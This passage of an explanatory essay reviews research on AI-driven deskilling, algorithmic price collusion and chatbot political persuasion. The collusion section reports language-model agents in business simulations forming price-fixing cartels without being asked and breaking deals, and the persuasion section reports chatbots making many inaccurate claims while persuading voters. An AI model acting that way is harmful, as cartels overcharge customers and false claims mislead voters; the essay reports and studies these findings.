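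The detection rate with AI strengthens this suspicion. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* describes a pooled analysis of 28 randomised trials, which found that AI raises adenoma detection by about a fifth. If the patients were similar and the doctors had lost no skill, the Polish clinics should have reached a detection rate of about 34% with AI, but they reached 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already lost skill when they worked without it. A change in patients would explain the low figure just as well.

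The Norwegian result is not conclusive either. AI mainly helps doctors find very small growths, and a count of polyps of 5 mm or more would not show a loss of skill in finding smaller ones. The Polish doctors were also switching between days with AI and days without it, so they may have looked less carefully on the days without it out of habit. Such complacency could wear off once AI was permanently removed, as it was in Norway. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but they are consistent with a smaller one.

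### Learning with an assistant

The evidence is stronger for Bainbridge's worry about the next generation, because researchers can randomly assign learners to work with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. The programmers with the assistant were not significantly faster at the tasks, and on a quiz taken afterwards without AI they averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would most need to supervise an AI. The programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned.

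Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write all the code averaged 39%. The seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, almost as much as the group without AI, and took only two and a half minutes longer than those four. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the keener learners may have been the ones who asked about concepts.

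In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran larger experiments with 1,222 people. In two of them, participants solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5 for about ten minutes. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they screened people with a short test before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, and those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%.

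A six-point gap after ten minutes is weak evidence about the effects of years of use, and participants' pay did not depend on how well they did. But trials with students have found similar results. Liu and colleagues describe one in which high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to act as a tutor reduced the harm but did not remove it.

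The forecast about sudden failure is the least tested. The closest test is the surprise removal of GPT-5, which in the first experiment made people more likely both to get problems wrong and to skip them. In the second, the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. Doing fractions for a few dollars is very different from flying a plane whose autopilot has just disconnected, and none of these experiments put people in charge of a failing system under time pressure.

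### Better results from less skilled people

The largest trial of AI in cancer screening found that it improved screening, contrary to what the evidence on over-reliance might suggest. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it.

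Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI. Cancers found between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that screening with AI was no worse.

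People who over-rely on an AI can still be more accurate overall with it than without it, if it is right often enough. In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects held at any error rate, the AI would improve overall accuracy as long as it was right more than 26% of the time. For students, whose accuracy fell more when the AI was wrong, the threshold would be about 42%.

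The AI's help can outweigh loss of skill in the same way. Suppose, using invented figures, that radiologists find 75 of every 100 cancers on their own, and that after years with AI they would find only 65. If the AI's marks help them catch half of the 35 they would now miss, they find about 82 in total. They do better than the original 75 as long as the marks help them catch more than ten of those 35. But the lost skill still matters when the AI is unavailable, because radiologists then find only 65, and when the AI fails to mark a cancer.

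The Swedish trial did not test how well radiologists read scans without AI afterwards, so it is not evidence against deskilling. It does count against any forecast that over-reliance would cancel out the benefits of AI in screening. Radiologists could lose skill without the service getting worse if the AI's contribution makes up for the loss.

Access to an accurate AI doesn't always help people much. In a randomised trial of 50 doctors, also in Sánchez's review, those with GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can quickly check a mark on an image, whereas checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, but it closely matches Bainbridge's point about operators who have to judge a computer that decides better than they do.

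### Work without simulators, checklists or mandatory reports

Airline pilots must pass regular simulator checks and work through written checklists, and airlines must report accidents and serious incidents. Most people who use AI at work have no comparable safeguards. If pilots' cognitive skills weaken despite these safeguards, the skills of people who use AI at work will probably weaken more.

There is some evidence that people lose skills when they rely on automation. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who had relied on an automated system, which did not use AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Evidence from competitive programming suggests what regular checks of unaided skill might do. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a practice site that does not enforce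 any limit on AI. Users whose practice looked more like AI use improved more slowly, except among those linked to two major contests that prohibit AI. The contests may have kept these users practising properly, or may have admitted people who already did. The study favours the second explanation, which would mean that such checks identify skilled people without making anyone more skilled.

Aviation is also a misleadingly frightening comparison. Bainbridge distinguished processes that people can safely shut down from those, such as an aircraft in flight, that somebody has to keep under control. Most office work can stop, and a programmer whose assistant fails can read the manual or wait until the next day. The forecast about sudden failure therefore applies poorly to that kind of work, but better to surgery or to an AI agent halfway through changing a live computer system. The forecast about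 missed errors applies more widely because it doesn't depend on an emergency.

Warnings built into the software are a rough equivalent of checklists. In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training received ChatGPT's advice on six cases, half of it seriously wrong. Some also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a margin of error of about six points. The traffic light is the kind of extra alarm Bainbridge discussed, and it has the weakness she pointed out, because it stays green if all the models make the same mistake.

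These forecasts are harder to score because reporting is not mandatory. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had not recognised how poor it was because each of them saw only one patient's alerts at a time. The Norwegian colonoscopy study was possible because the country keeps a national register of how well doctors do these examinations. No such register exists for programmers or accountants, so the scarcity of reported harm in those jobs is weak evidence that their skills are not declining.

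## Competition economics and price collusion by algorithms

Price collusion can also go unreported for years, because the customers who pay for it rarely know about it. Firms collude when they keep prices above the competitive level instead of undercutting one another. In tacit collusion they do so without an agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. Tacit collusion is generally legal, and competition specialists long thought it was hard to achieve. When firms began using software to set prices, some specialists warned that it would make tacit collusion easier, and others replied that it probably would not.

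### The warning and the reply

The best-known warning came from two law professors, Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, who had released a first version by April 2015. The published article, *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion* (Ezrachi and Stucke, 2017), describes four scenarios.

| Scenario | How prices rise | Legal position, according to the article |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger | People agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the agreement | Illegal |
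| Hub and spoke | Competitors use the same pricing algorithm | Depends on purpose and effect |
| Predictable agent | Each firm separately designs software that reacts to rivals in predictable ways | Perhaps illegal if the firm's motive was to raise prices |
| Digital eye | Software told only to maximise profit learns by itself that high prices pay | Unclear |

The first two scenarios need no new behaviour from the software. The fourth is a forecast about AI that rests on mechanism transfer, since a rival's expected retaliation should make a price cut unprofitable whether a person or a program sets the price. Ezrachi and Stucke thought software would be better than people at keeping prices high, because it can match a rival's price cut before the rival wins many customers, and it does not get angry or fear prison. But they gave no probability or date, and they said tacit collusion was not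 necessarily the most likely outcome.

The economist Ulrich Schwalbe gave the sceptics' reply in *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion* (2018), drawing on computer science and on experiments in which people act as competing firms. In those experiments, communication was vital to collusion when there were more than two firms. Schwalbe concluded that algorithmic collusion was much harder to achieve than legal scholars had often assumed and was "not a particularly relevant competitive concern at present".

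### When collusion can last

Both sides could accept the standard theory of repeated games. Suppose two firms set prices repeatedly. Each earns $\pi^C$ per period while both keep prices high. A firm that undercuts the other earns a larger profit, $\pi^D$, for one period. After that, both charge the competitive price forever, and each earns $\pi^N$ per period. The discount factor $\delta$ is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period.

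Colluding for ever is worth $\pi^C/(1-\delta)$, and undercutting is worth $\pi^D + \delta\pi^N/(1-\delta)$. Collusion lasts if the first is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by $1-\delta$ and rearranging gives

$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{\pi^D-\pi^N}.$$

If a firm earns 100 by undercutting, 50 by colluding and 0 by competing, the threshold is one half. If more firms share the same 100, each has less to lose by cheating, so the threshold rises to two thirds with three firms and three quarters with four.

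Real firms should pass this test easily. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a firm that sets prices annually has a discount factor of about 0.95, and one that sets them daily has a factor above 0.999. If a price cut goes unnoticed for $k$ periods, $\delta^k$ replaces $\delta$ in the condition. At 5% interest, a firm in the two-firm example would have to cheat undetected for more than 14 years for cheating to be profitable, assuming that the market lasts and retaliation is certain. Speed, which Ezrachi and Stucke emphasised, therefore makes little difference in this simple model, although it matters more where firms are impatient or might soon leave the market.

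The condition determines when collusion can survive, but not how it starts. Charging the competitive price for ever is also stable, since neither firm gains by changing its price alone. To collude without talking, firms have to arrive at compatible high prices and come to expect the same punishment for cutting them. The sceptics doubted that firms could do this, and only experiments could show whether learning software could.

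### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran that experiment with Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered only what both firms had charged in the previous period. It kept a table with an estimate of the long-run profit, $Q$, from charging each price in each of the 225 possible situations. After every period, it updated one entry:

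$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\left(\pi + \delta \max Q_{\text{next}}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $\max Q_{\text{next}}$ is the best estimate for the situation that follows, and $\alpha$ sets how fast new experience replaces old. The programs tried random prices often at first and less as time went on. Nobody told them to collude, and they could not communicate.

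The team measured collusion by the profit gain, which is 0% at competitive profits and 100% when the firms together earn as much as a monopolist who owned both. The gain was between 70% and 90% across the settings they tried.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a program that has learned badly might overlook a profitable price cut. Calvano and colleagues describe an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning programs restricted output even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future, and so could not have been colluding. To rule out failed learning, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price and watched how the other responded. In a typical case, both had been charging 1.78, and the other program responded by cutting its own price to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered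 the first program's total discounted profits in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3% to 4%.

The programs also competed when the discount factor was below about 0.40, the theoretical threshold for collusion in this market. The main experiments used 0.95. When the team lowered it to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%, and the coarse list of prices alone could explain a gain of up to about 12%. Oddly, the gain rose a little at even lower values, which suggests that some faulty learning remained. In about half the sessions, each program had found a best response to the other, and in the rest it usually came close.

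A second objection, that the programs learn too slowly, is harder to answer. At mid-range settings, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if prices changed every five minutes. Profits began to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its software in a simulation first. But when the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20% before recovering. Much of what each program had learned was specific to its old partner, which is consistent with the sceptics' emphasis on coordination.

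### Petrol stations in Germany

According to the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (2019), there was still no real-world evidence in February 2019 that algorithms had colluded on their own. The first substantial field study examined German petrol stations. The Danish company a2i Systems began offering AI pricing to station operators there in 2017, according to Oxera's *The risks of using algorithms in business* (2020).

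Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which petrol stations had bought pricing software, so they looked for structural breaks (abrupt, lasting changes) in signs of automated pricing at each station. Most breaks came at about the time the software became widely available. Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't, and a manager might buy it because local profits were already changing. The team therefore used adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, since those decisions are less likely to be a response to conditions at one station.

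A working paper that Assad released in 2020 gives these estimates:

| Local market | Change in profit margins |
|---|---|
| Station with no local competitor | none |
| Stations with competitors, on average | +9% |
| Two stations, one adopts | none |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |

The first row matters because software that merely forecast demand better or saved labour should have helped stations without competitors too. The last two rows suggest that margins rise only when the programs compete with each other.

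The results do not show how the software raised margins. The researchers could not inspect it, so they could not force a price cut as Calvano and colleagues did. Two stations may also have bought their software from the same supplier, which would make this a case of shared software. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, discuss that possibility in a shorter article with the same main title. The results are good evidence that pricing software weakened competition in this market, but weaker evidence that programs learned to collude independently.

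### Language models as price-setters

A language model is already trained before it starts setting prices, so slow learning is less of an obstacle. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for two firms in the market Calvano's team had used. In each of 300 periods, each model received recent prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn, and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or that the competitor was a machine. The two models could communicate only through prices.

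Prices ended above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. One version repeated that profit was important, and the other said that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. In 2026 the researchers ran the first version again with GPT-5.2. Because the market was the same, the results can be put on Calvano's scale.

| Price-setter | Firms | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 | 85% |
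| Q-learning | 3 | 64% |
| Q-learning | 4 | 56% |
| GPT-4, told again to focus on profit | 2 | close to 100% |
| GPT-4, told that undercutting sells more | 2 | about 55% |
| GPT-5.2, told again to focus on profit | 2 | about 43% |

The models' notes help explain the prices. The researchers rewound the GPT-4 runs, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by a similar amount.

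It is less clear that the models were colluding in Calvano's sense. When one GPT-4 agent cut its price by 10 cents, the other's next price was on average about 1 cent lower under the profit-focused instructions and about 0.2 cents lower under the other version. The Q-learning programs punished price cuts more harshly. When agents with different instructions competed, the one that charged less earned more. Some prices even exceeded the monopoly level and were higher than a profit-maximising cartel would set. Customers pay too much either way, but high prices caused by poor judgement may not last once a firm notices that it could earn more by undercutting.

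The effect also depends on which agents are competing. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that pairs of identical agents told to be patient kept prices high. Differences between the agents, for example in patience, weakened collusion, though differences in model size alone did not. Telling two patient agents to avoid collusion pushed prices 29% below the competitive level. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models that chose quantities of several goods divided the market between them.

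Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu (Alibaba's second-hand marketplace) among companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing. Nobody has yet published a study like the German one on how this has affected prices.

### Cartels by email

More advanced models have formed cartels in simulations where they can talk to each other. The testing company Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models operate competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year. In February 2026 Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel there. Its successor Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less than earlier models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The tendency returned in Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it was the only one of three models to initiate collusion in the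 Arena, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

The cartels were not very stable. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a July 2026 round in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). That headline is wrong about the winner, because the $11,182 the article credits to Opus 5 came from a separate test without competitors. TechFeed reports about $7,400 for Sol and about $7,000 for Opus 5 in the Arena.

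These results are consistent with Schwalbe's argument that communication is what makes collusion feasible. They suggest that a pricing agent with an email account might join an ordinary illegal cartel without being asked, which is a different danger from the one Ezrachi and Stucke stressed in their fourth scenario.

### What the courts have dealt with

The early prosecutions are examples of the messenger scenario. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged David Topkins, who had agreed with other sellers to fix the prices of posters on Amazon and to use algorithms to coordinate their price changes. British authorities pursued a similar case in 2016. People made the agreements in both cases, so neither shows whether software can learn to collude.

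Shared software has caused more legal difficulty. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software used private data from competing landlords to recommend rents, and the company agreed to settle in November 2025. But in August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas Strip hotels that had licensed pricing software from a common supplier. Both complaints concerned what competitors gave to, or bought from, a shared supplier. Even if every allegation were true, the cases would support the hub-and-spoke warning but would not test the forecast about independent learning.

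Competition law is hard to apply to algorithms that learn independently, because a violation usually requires an agreement. Harrington (2018) argued that collusion by autonomous software does not violate the main US ban on price-fixing agreements. Enforcers may still hold firms responsible for not understanding their software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Firms also can't rule out collusion by asking the model, even though GPT-4's response to the researchers was that it would not help anyone collude.

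### Which forecast did better

Ezrachi and Stucke were right that software could learn to keep prices high without an agreement, and Calvano's experiment supports the mechanism they relied on. Whether this has harmed customers remains uncertain. The German study is the best evidence of harm, but it covers only one industry and cannot distinguish Ezrachi and Stucke's second scenario from their fourth. Their forecast also did not specify a market, the size of the effect or a date.

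Schwalbe's most specific argument has held up less well. Q-learning programs colluded in groups of three and four without communicating, although less than in pairs. The experiments with people were a poor guide, perhaps because people cannot practise for 850,000 rounds as the programs did. He was right that coordination is difficult, since the programs learned slowly and had trouble with new partners. His judgement that collusion was not much of a concern "at present" may have been correct in 2018 for programs that learn independently. It looks doubtful for pricing software in general, because German petrol stations had begun to adopt such software in 2017.

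The most useful forecast came from the economist Timo Klein, who took the sceptics' objection seriously. In the 2020 Oxera article, he identified the long learning period as a practical obstacle to collusion and suggested that advances in AI might overcome it sooner than people expected. Just over three years later, GPT-4 reached high prices within 300 periods. Klein gave no date either, but he named the obstacle that mattered, and anyone could have checked whether it still held whenever a new kind of model came out.

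Testing real pricing software directly would be more informative than another simulation. Calvano and colleagues point out that courts and competition authorities can demand a firm's algorithm and run it in a model of its own market. If the authorities forced a price cut and the rival's software retaliated, they would have the evidence of punishment that is missing from the German data.

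## Political communication and fears of AI election manipulation

Before the 2024 elections, hardly anyone doubted that AI could produce fake pictures, voices and news stories at almost no cost. People disagreed about whether these fakes would sway voters, whereas the dispute over pricing software was about what the programs could do. Those who reasoned from social media and propaganda expected the fakes to sway voters, but researchers who had measured the effects of political messages expected very little to change.

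### Two forecasts for 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. Almost three billion people were due to vote in that time, and the Forum tied the danger to the misuse of generative AI. The ranking came from a survey of about 1,400 risk experts, policymakers and industry leaders in September 2023, according to Commercial Risk's *AI-driven disinformation tops WEF's global risk list as elections loom*. It did not give the probability of harm or predict how many votes would change or where.

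Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, examined the arguments that AI would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality, and tailor it to each reader. They listed a fourth argument, that chatbots would misinform well-meaning users by mistake, but did not examine it. They accepted that AI could do much of this, but thought the effects on the public would be modest at best.

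On quantity, they argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user saw very few of them, and a small group of highly active users consumed most of them. These users tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they had no trouble finding what they wanted. Additional false stories would have to compete for the same limited attention.

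They pointed out that most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see the higher-quality fakes. AI could also help honest journalists. Reliable content is so much more common that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable content to shift the overall balance toward misleading content. As for tailored messages, they cited studies in which targeted political advertising had small and inconsistent effects, and noted that AI does not make it cheaper to reach people. Simon and Altay later applied the same reasoning to elections in *Generative AI and elections*.

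This is mechanism transfer, because the limits come from voters' attention and loyalties, which don't depend on who or what writes the message. The opposing forecast also had a causal chain, from cheap production to wide exposure to changed votes, but only the first link had good evidence. Simon and colleagues acknowledged as a boundary condition that their evidence came mostly from rich democracies with competitive media.

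### How little campaigns persuade

The strongest evidence that votes are hard to change comes from the United States. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new studies. The earlier experiments covered mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising by real campaigns.

| Type of contact in the earlier experiments | Average effect in percentage points (95% interval) |
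|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.1 (−0.3 to 0.6) |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.1 (−0.2 to 4.5) |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 (−2.5 to 1.4) |
| Primary election | 4.5 (−1.4 to 10.4) |
| Ballot measure | 3.2 (1.4 to 5.0) |

"The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) gives a best guess that contact in the last two months of a general election persuades about one voter in 800. Its most optimistic estimate is one in 175.

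For their own studies, the researchers worked with an organisation that sends canvassers to people's doors. In the randomised studies, the organisation first enrolled voters in an online survey with dozens of questions, so that voters would not connect the survey with the canvass. Canvassers then gave a political message to some of the voters who answered the door and an unrelated message to the rest, and the organisation surveyed both groups again. In late August 2016, its canvassers raised support for the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio. The gain had disappeared by election day, and the same canvassing closer to the vote had no detectable effect. The canvassers had shown they could persuade voters a year earlier, when they moved voters in Philadelphia's Democratic mayoral primary by about 11 points.

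Kalla and Broockman explain the pattern by the information voters already have. In a general election, most people choose by party label, and by the last weeks they have heard all the arguments they are likely to remember. Party labels don't distinguish the candidates in a primary, and ballot measures usually have none. They also list possibilities their evidence could not rule out, including that campaigns would develop more persuasive messages.

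### What observers found in 2024

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in the year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some of these were parodies, and many were ordinary campaign material, such as a speech translated into a language the candidate does not speak. In another case, Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government.

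Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that the content in each of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. The News Literacy Project found that cruder fakes were seven times as common as AI in misinformation about the US election. In India, for example, somebody cut the word "not" out of a recording to make an opposition leader appear to predict his opponent's victory.

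The best-known deepfake of the year was a phone message in President Biden's voice telling people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. A street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, and the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. False stories about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief dominated the last weeks of the campaign, and these did not depend on AI. PolitiFact also quotes a researcher who thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between the parties.

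A list of known deepfakes can't show how many there were. It omits fakes that nobody recognised and is likely to omit most of those sent in private messages. The German Marshall Fund's list has 133 entries, though it covers a longer period. *WIRED*'s list included at least one video made with a human actor. AI-generated text is even harder to identify than video. The cost comparison is also weak, because a few hundred dollars is trivial for one video, but ten thousand videos at that price would cost millions. Neither the list nor the costs measure whether anyone changed their vote. Kapoor and Narayanan had also predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a flood of effective misinformation, so they were judging their own forecast.

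Sceptics attributed the mild outcome to weak demand, but fear of legal trouble and reputational damage may also have contributed. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) finds that influencers and political consultants made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote a candidate, because they wanted to avoid these risks. If so, the fine in New Hampshire may have done more than weak demand to keep the number of deceptive fakes low, and the warnings may have helped to prevent what they predicted. The explanation matters because foreign governments and anonymous accounts have much less to fear from a fine.

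### Conversations that change opinions

Earlier studies that found small effects from political communication did not predict how well AI would argue. In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* published two sets of large experiments in which people discussed politics with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them.

The *Science* paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated how far they agreed with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The *Nature* paper, by Hause Lin and colleagues, was about candidates instead of issues. *AI chatbots can effectively sway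 voters* (Waldron, 2026) gives its main results. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

| Conversation | Participants | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| British issues, model told only to be persuasive | 76,977 in all | 8.3 |
| British issues, model told to use facts and evidence | as above | 10.6 |
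| British issues, most persuasive combination (estimate) | as above | 15.9 |
| US election, likely Trump voters, pro-Harris model | about 2,300 in all | 3.9 |
| US election, likely Harris voters, pro-Trump model | as above | 1.5 |
| Canadian election, opposition voters | 1,530 in all | about 10 |
| Polish election, opposition voters | 2,118 in all | about 10 |

Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the shift again reached double digits. Kalla and Broockman's theory predicts this order of effects, with the smallest in a presidential election between two familiar parties, but it gives no reason to expect shifts as large as 10 points.

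A four-point shift on this scale does not mean that 4% of people changed their vote. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 out of 100 in favour of Harris will still vote for Trump. The chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

In the British study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later, and Vargiu and Nai put the figure for the American participants at roughly a third. The effect was therefore more than momentary, but a campaign that wanted all of it on election day would have to reach people shortly before the vote, when Kalla and Broockman found them hardest to persuade.

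Models persuaded people most when they made many factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Instructing models to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, so Simon and colleagues were right to doubt the fears about personalised persuasion.

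Accuracy fell as the number of claims grew. Across the British study, 81% of claims were accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to rely on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The models made an average of 5.6 claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate, but in the most persuasive conditions they made about 22, 30% of them inaccurate. The inaccurate claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because when the researchers told one model to make facts up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, an author of both papers, suspects that a model pushed for more facts runs out of true ones. In all three countries of the *Nature* study, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones.

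### From paid surveys to real voters

These experiments differ from a real campaign in that the researchers paid participants for their attention. The British study gives an idea of how much this matters. Participants who only read a 200-word AI-written message moved by about 7 points, while campaign mail shortly before a general election has almost no effect on voters. Opinions on issues probably shift more easily than votes, which would explain some of the gap. But conversation with a chatbot added only about 3 points, so most of the persuasion in the survey did not depend on conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages.

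*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with real campaign material in two experiments with 10,417 Americans. In the first, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower college fees, and more than half of the average change in attitudes remained after five weeks. In the second, chatbots were no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

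Chen and colleagues separate persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. They estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But nobody knew how to get millions of voters to argue with a chatbot, whereas a campaign can buy millions of views of an advertisement.

The effect on an election depends on the product of these steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of voters have such a conversation, that it changes the votes of 3% of them, and that a third of the change lasts until election day. That would change 0.05% of votes, or 500 in every million. If half of all voters had such conversations, it would change 5,000 in every million, enough to decide a close election. Exposure on that scale could happen without a campaign, because hundreds of millions of people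 already use chatbots every week and some of them ask about politics, so a political slant in a popular chatbot would reach them.

Later experiments suggest the models are even more capable. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. The AI moved people 4.6 points further. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had since had coaching. Its advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. That may matter less near an election if voters have by then absorbed the arguments they care about, but none of these experiments studied people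 deciding how to vote in a campaign's final weeks.

Changes in opinion may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The models and techniques that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the fact-heavy approach produced the fewest. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause. Kalla and Broockman likewise found that canvassers could raise turnout in a general election but could not change how people voted. AI might therefore affect an election mainly by getting one side's supporters to vote, a possibility that Simon and colleagues did not discuss.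 However, signing a petition at the end of a paid survey is much easier than going out to vote.

### Influence campaigns since 2024

The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* reported in December 2025 that there was still little evidence of large-scale malicious persuasion with conversational AI. Political campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters by June 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues published their comparison of AI with debaters.

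Since 2024, OpenAI has reported banning accounts belonging to covert influence campaigns, which have used ChatGPT to write articles and comments and to translate text. In August 2024 it banned the accounts of an Iranian operation that had written about the US presidential election and other subjects. The operators published articles on websites posing as news outlets and posted comments on social media, but few people seem to have responded.

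The content OpenAI observed was the kind of cheaply produced material that people worried about AI election manipulation had predicted. It drew little attention, which supports the sceptics' view that reaching an audience is harder than producing material. But OpenAI can observe only its own users, so an operator who runs an open model on a private computer would not appear in its records. Counts of likes and shares also don't measure whether anyone changed their vote.

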